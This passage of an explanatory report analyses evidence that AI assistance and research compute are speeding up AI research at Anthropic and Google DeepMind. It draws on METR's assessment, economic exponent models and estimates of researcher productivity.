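But a company can also raise this ratio by employing fewer people. If it halved its research staff and kept all its chips, each remaining researcher would produce about 1.3 times as much, but the company's total output would fall by about a third. The ratio therefore predicts a recruit's productivity better than it predicts the company's progress. Meta's offer shows that its managers and recruits thought chips were valuable, but they could have misjudged how valuable.

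### Anthropic's pace since October 2025

The most detailed outside study of a company's research speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

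METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

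This measures research unusually well because METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If METR is right, the extra progress must have come mostly from better methods or data, unless Anthropic had adapted its models more closely to the benchmarks. But the index covers well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models already score near the maximum on many of them.

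METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Readers can't check this guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which would have been especially useful for judging the role of research compute. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making its models more capable.

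*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, offers another explanation. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. AI agents were too weak at the time to have caused this. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so Anthropic may have benefited from the same kind of training a year later. METR acknowledges that other factors influenced the start of the acceleration, which fits this explanation. It still credits AI with most of the current acceleration, possibly because of the redacted evidence.

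### How much faster researchers would have to work

If a company's models start improving twice as fast and nothing else has changed, the company must have sped up its researchers by more than twofold, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve because companies find better methods and use more training compute. If the two had contributed equally and training compute kept growing at the same rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast for models to improve twice as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

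Better methods in turn require both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two are equally important and research compute stays on its old trend, researchers' work has to increase by the square of the increase in the speed at which methods improve. For methods to improve two to three times as fast, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten times, because a field that moves faster uses up its easy improvements sooner. Anthropic's employees informally report a twelvefold gain.

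Kwa (2026) reached a much lower figure from the amount of code Anthropic's employees produce. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped only with coding, their output would be multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. The result hardly changes if coding and other work are mild complements or substitutes. It falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI helps less with the most important code.

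The amount of code is a poor measure of its value, though. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain. In an early-2025 trial that Kwa cites, developers who could use AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for similar work. Adjusting for this would reduce the gain to about twofold.

Self-reports may be even less reliable. Developers in that early-2025 trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had slowed them by about 20%. Anthropic's researchers have much better AI systems and more practice with them, but their own figures still need independent checking.

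More research compute could explain why a gain well below tenfold was enough. Using Greenblatt's exponents of 0.55 for researchers' work and 0.45 for compute, Kwa calculates that a 2.8-fold gain in researchers' work alone makes research 1.77 times as fast, less than the two- to threefold improvement Cotra thinks is necessary. If research compute also rose to 2.8 times its old trend, research would go 2.8 times as fast, which is within that range. But researchers' work may have sped up further since the spring, so these figures don't prove that Anthropic expanded its research compute.

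### Dividing the credit with research compute

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became faster would have had a strong reason to expand its research compute, because faster researchers can propose and program more experiments, which need chips to run on. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but this doesn't rule out faster growth in research compute.

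With Greenblatt's exponents, the return on one more chip depends on the ratio of researchers' work to compute:

extra research from one more chip = 0.45 × A × (L / K)^0.55

L is researchers' work, including the help they get from AI. If AI doubles L, each extra chip adds more research than before. A company that can buy chips at a constant price should therefore keep adding them until K has also doubled, restoring the original ratio of K to L.

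Doubling researchers' work alone makes research 2^0.55 = 1.46 times as fast, and doubling compute alone makes it 2^0.45 = 1.37 times as fast. Doubling both makes it twice as fast. Because the two effects multiply, Tadepalli divides the credit on a logarithmic scale, with 55% for researchers' work and 45% for compute. Of the 80% that METR credited to AI, this split leaves 0.55 × 80% = 44% with AI and moves 0.45 × 80% = 36% to research compute. Other factors still account for the remaining 20%.

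The result depends heavily on the exponent. The table repeats the calculation with two values from the economic models.

| Compute exponent | Credit to AI assistance | Credit to research compute | Other factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (Douglas and Verstyuk) | 64% | 16% | 20% |
| 0.45 (Greenblatt) | 44% | 36% | 20% |
| 0.67 (Ho and Whitfill) | 26% | 54% | 20% |

The argument assumes that each additional chip costs the same. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, Tadepalli concedes that this is probably false. Anthropic has to buy extra chips or take them from model training and paying customers, and either can become more expensive as it needs more. Anthropic would then expand its research compute by less, and more of the acceleration would be due to AI.

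Tadepalli calculates that the cost would have to grow about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute to restore AI's share to 80%. At that rate, a company whose researchers became four times as productive would expand its research compute only 1.5-fold instead of fourfold. If researchers and compute are complements, AI's share would stay below 75% even if the cost quadrupled with every doubling.

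Anthropic might also have been slow to reallocate its chips. Under this explanation, AI would deserve 80% of the credit only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds this implausible because leading laboratories constantly reconsider how to allocate their compute.

Some of METR's interviews support the idea that chips became more important. Barlark quotes one researcher who was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Another described trying ten ideas at once to see which worked. If code used to be the scarce input, AI help with coding would have made extra compute more useful.

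In the CES formula with equal weights and ρ at −0.2, ten times the compute multiplies research output by 2.8 if researchers work at their original speed, and by 3.6 if AI has already made them ten times as productive. An estimate of the compute elasticity made before researchers had AI assistance could therefore be too low now.

However, nobody has publicly shown that Anthropic's research compute rose above its old trend. If it had been growing fourfold a year and researchers' work then doubled over one year, Tadepalli's argument would require research compute to grow eightfold that year. You's figures show total compute spending growing about fourfold a year since 2023, but they don't show whether spending on research compute grew faster in the last year.

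Tadepalli also suggests that METR may have credited AI with the effect of extra research compute because Anthropic had a reason to add that compute only once AI had made its researchers faster. The two divisions would then measure different things. Anthropic would have lost the gains from both AI assistance and extra compute if AI assistance had never arrived, but only the gain from extra compute if it had had AI assistance and kept research compute on its old trend.

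The distinction matters for Anthropic's safety rules, which set a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra, the pace must be twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the increase must plausibly come from AI doing research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic told prospective investors that it might reach this threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has. If extra research compute is counted separately from AI's research, Anthropic could use it to double its pace without meeting the second condition.

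### Google DeepMind's steadier pace

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate.

The model Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind credited to more compute and more organisational investment. If the extra compute went into training the model, it made the model stronger but didn't necessarily make research faster. The report is therefore better evidence that AI coding doesn't automatically speed up progress than it is evidence that research compute speeds it up.

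If improvements were becoming harder to find, steady progress could still have depended on growing research compute. Kwa calculates that, with Greenblatt's exponents, tripling compute every year multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, was more optimistic a few weeks later. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). The situation may have changed since October, or AI may have contributed to recent models without raising the long-run trend. An executive's explanation is also weaker evidence than a measurement.

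Anthropic and DeepMind used different indexes, so their results are hard to compare. Anthropic's earlier pace may also have been unusually slow, in which case a return to a normal pace would look like an acceleration. METR lists this among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

### Running researchers on chips

Besides running experiments on their chips, AI companies can now use them to run AI agents that do some of the researchers' work, such as writing code, launching experiments and analysing the results. This is inference compute, but its effect on research is more like hiring people than buying laboratory equipment.

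A company has to divide its chips between running agents and training test models, but economic models often include only one of these uses.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 chips, and its human researchers do as much work as agents running on another 100 chips. Suppose also that agents can do everything people do, and that the exponents are 0.55 for researchers' work and 0.45 for experiments. The table shows the best way to divide the chips between agents and experiments as the number of chips grows. Output is 100 when the laboratory has 100 chips and uses them all for experiments.

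| Chips | Running experiments | Running agents | Output with agents | Output if all chips run experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 100.5 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 495 | 505 | 553 | 282 |
| 10,000 | 4,545 | 5,455 | 5,075 | 794 |

Agents bring almost no benefit at first, because every chip that runs an agent is unavailable for experiments. Agents become very valuable once the laboratory has far more chips than people. Ten times the chips then brings 5.5 times the research with agents, compared with 2.8 times without them. After a further tenfold increase in chips, research grows almost in proportion to their number.

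As the number of chips grows, the best share for agents approaches 55%, the exponent on researchers' work. Anthropic's 12% figure for AI-driven research is far below that. If it mainly covers running agents, Anthropic probably doesn't treat them as full replacements for its staff. METR likewise found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers saw signs that this might change soon.

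The example also treats a hundred agents as one researcher working a hundred times as fast, which ignores the limits on parallel work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold gain more strictly, as AI being as useful as letting every employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Running four times as many agents usually achieves less than that.

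Better models also change the balance between chips used for agents and chips used for experiments. A new model may do the same research work with fewer chips, which frees some for experiments. Or it may do work that previous agents couldn't, which makes it worth running more agents. It may also choose experiments so well that the company needs fewer of them, as the best AI researchers in *TasteVal* did.

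Research and customers compete for a company's chips, so a company that uses more of them for research agents and experiments has fewer left to earn the revenue that pays for new ones. Larsen and Dean's proposal relies on this competition, since a company that had to cut back research could use the freed chips to serve more customers. But a company racing its rivals might turn customers away to make room for research. The extra computing power would then speed up its research even if it bought no new chips.
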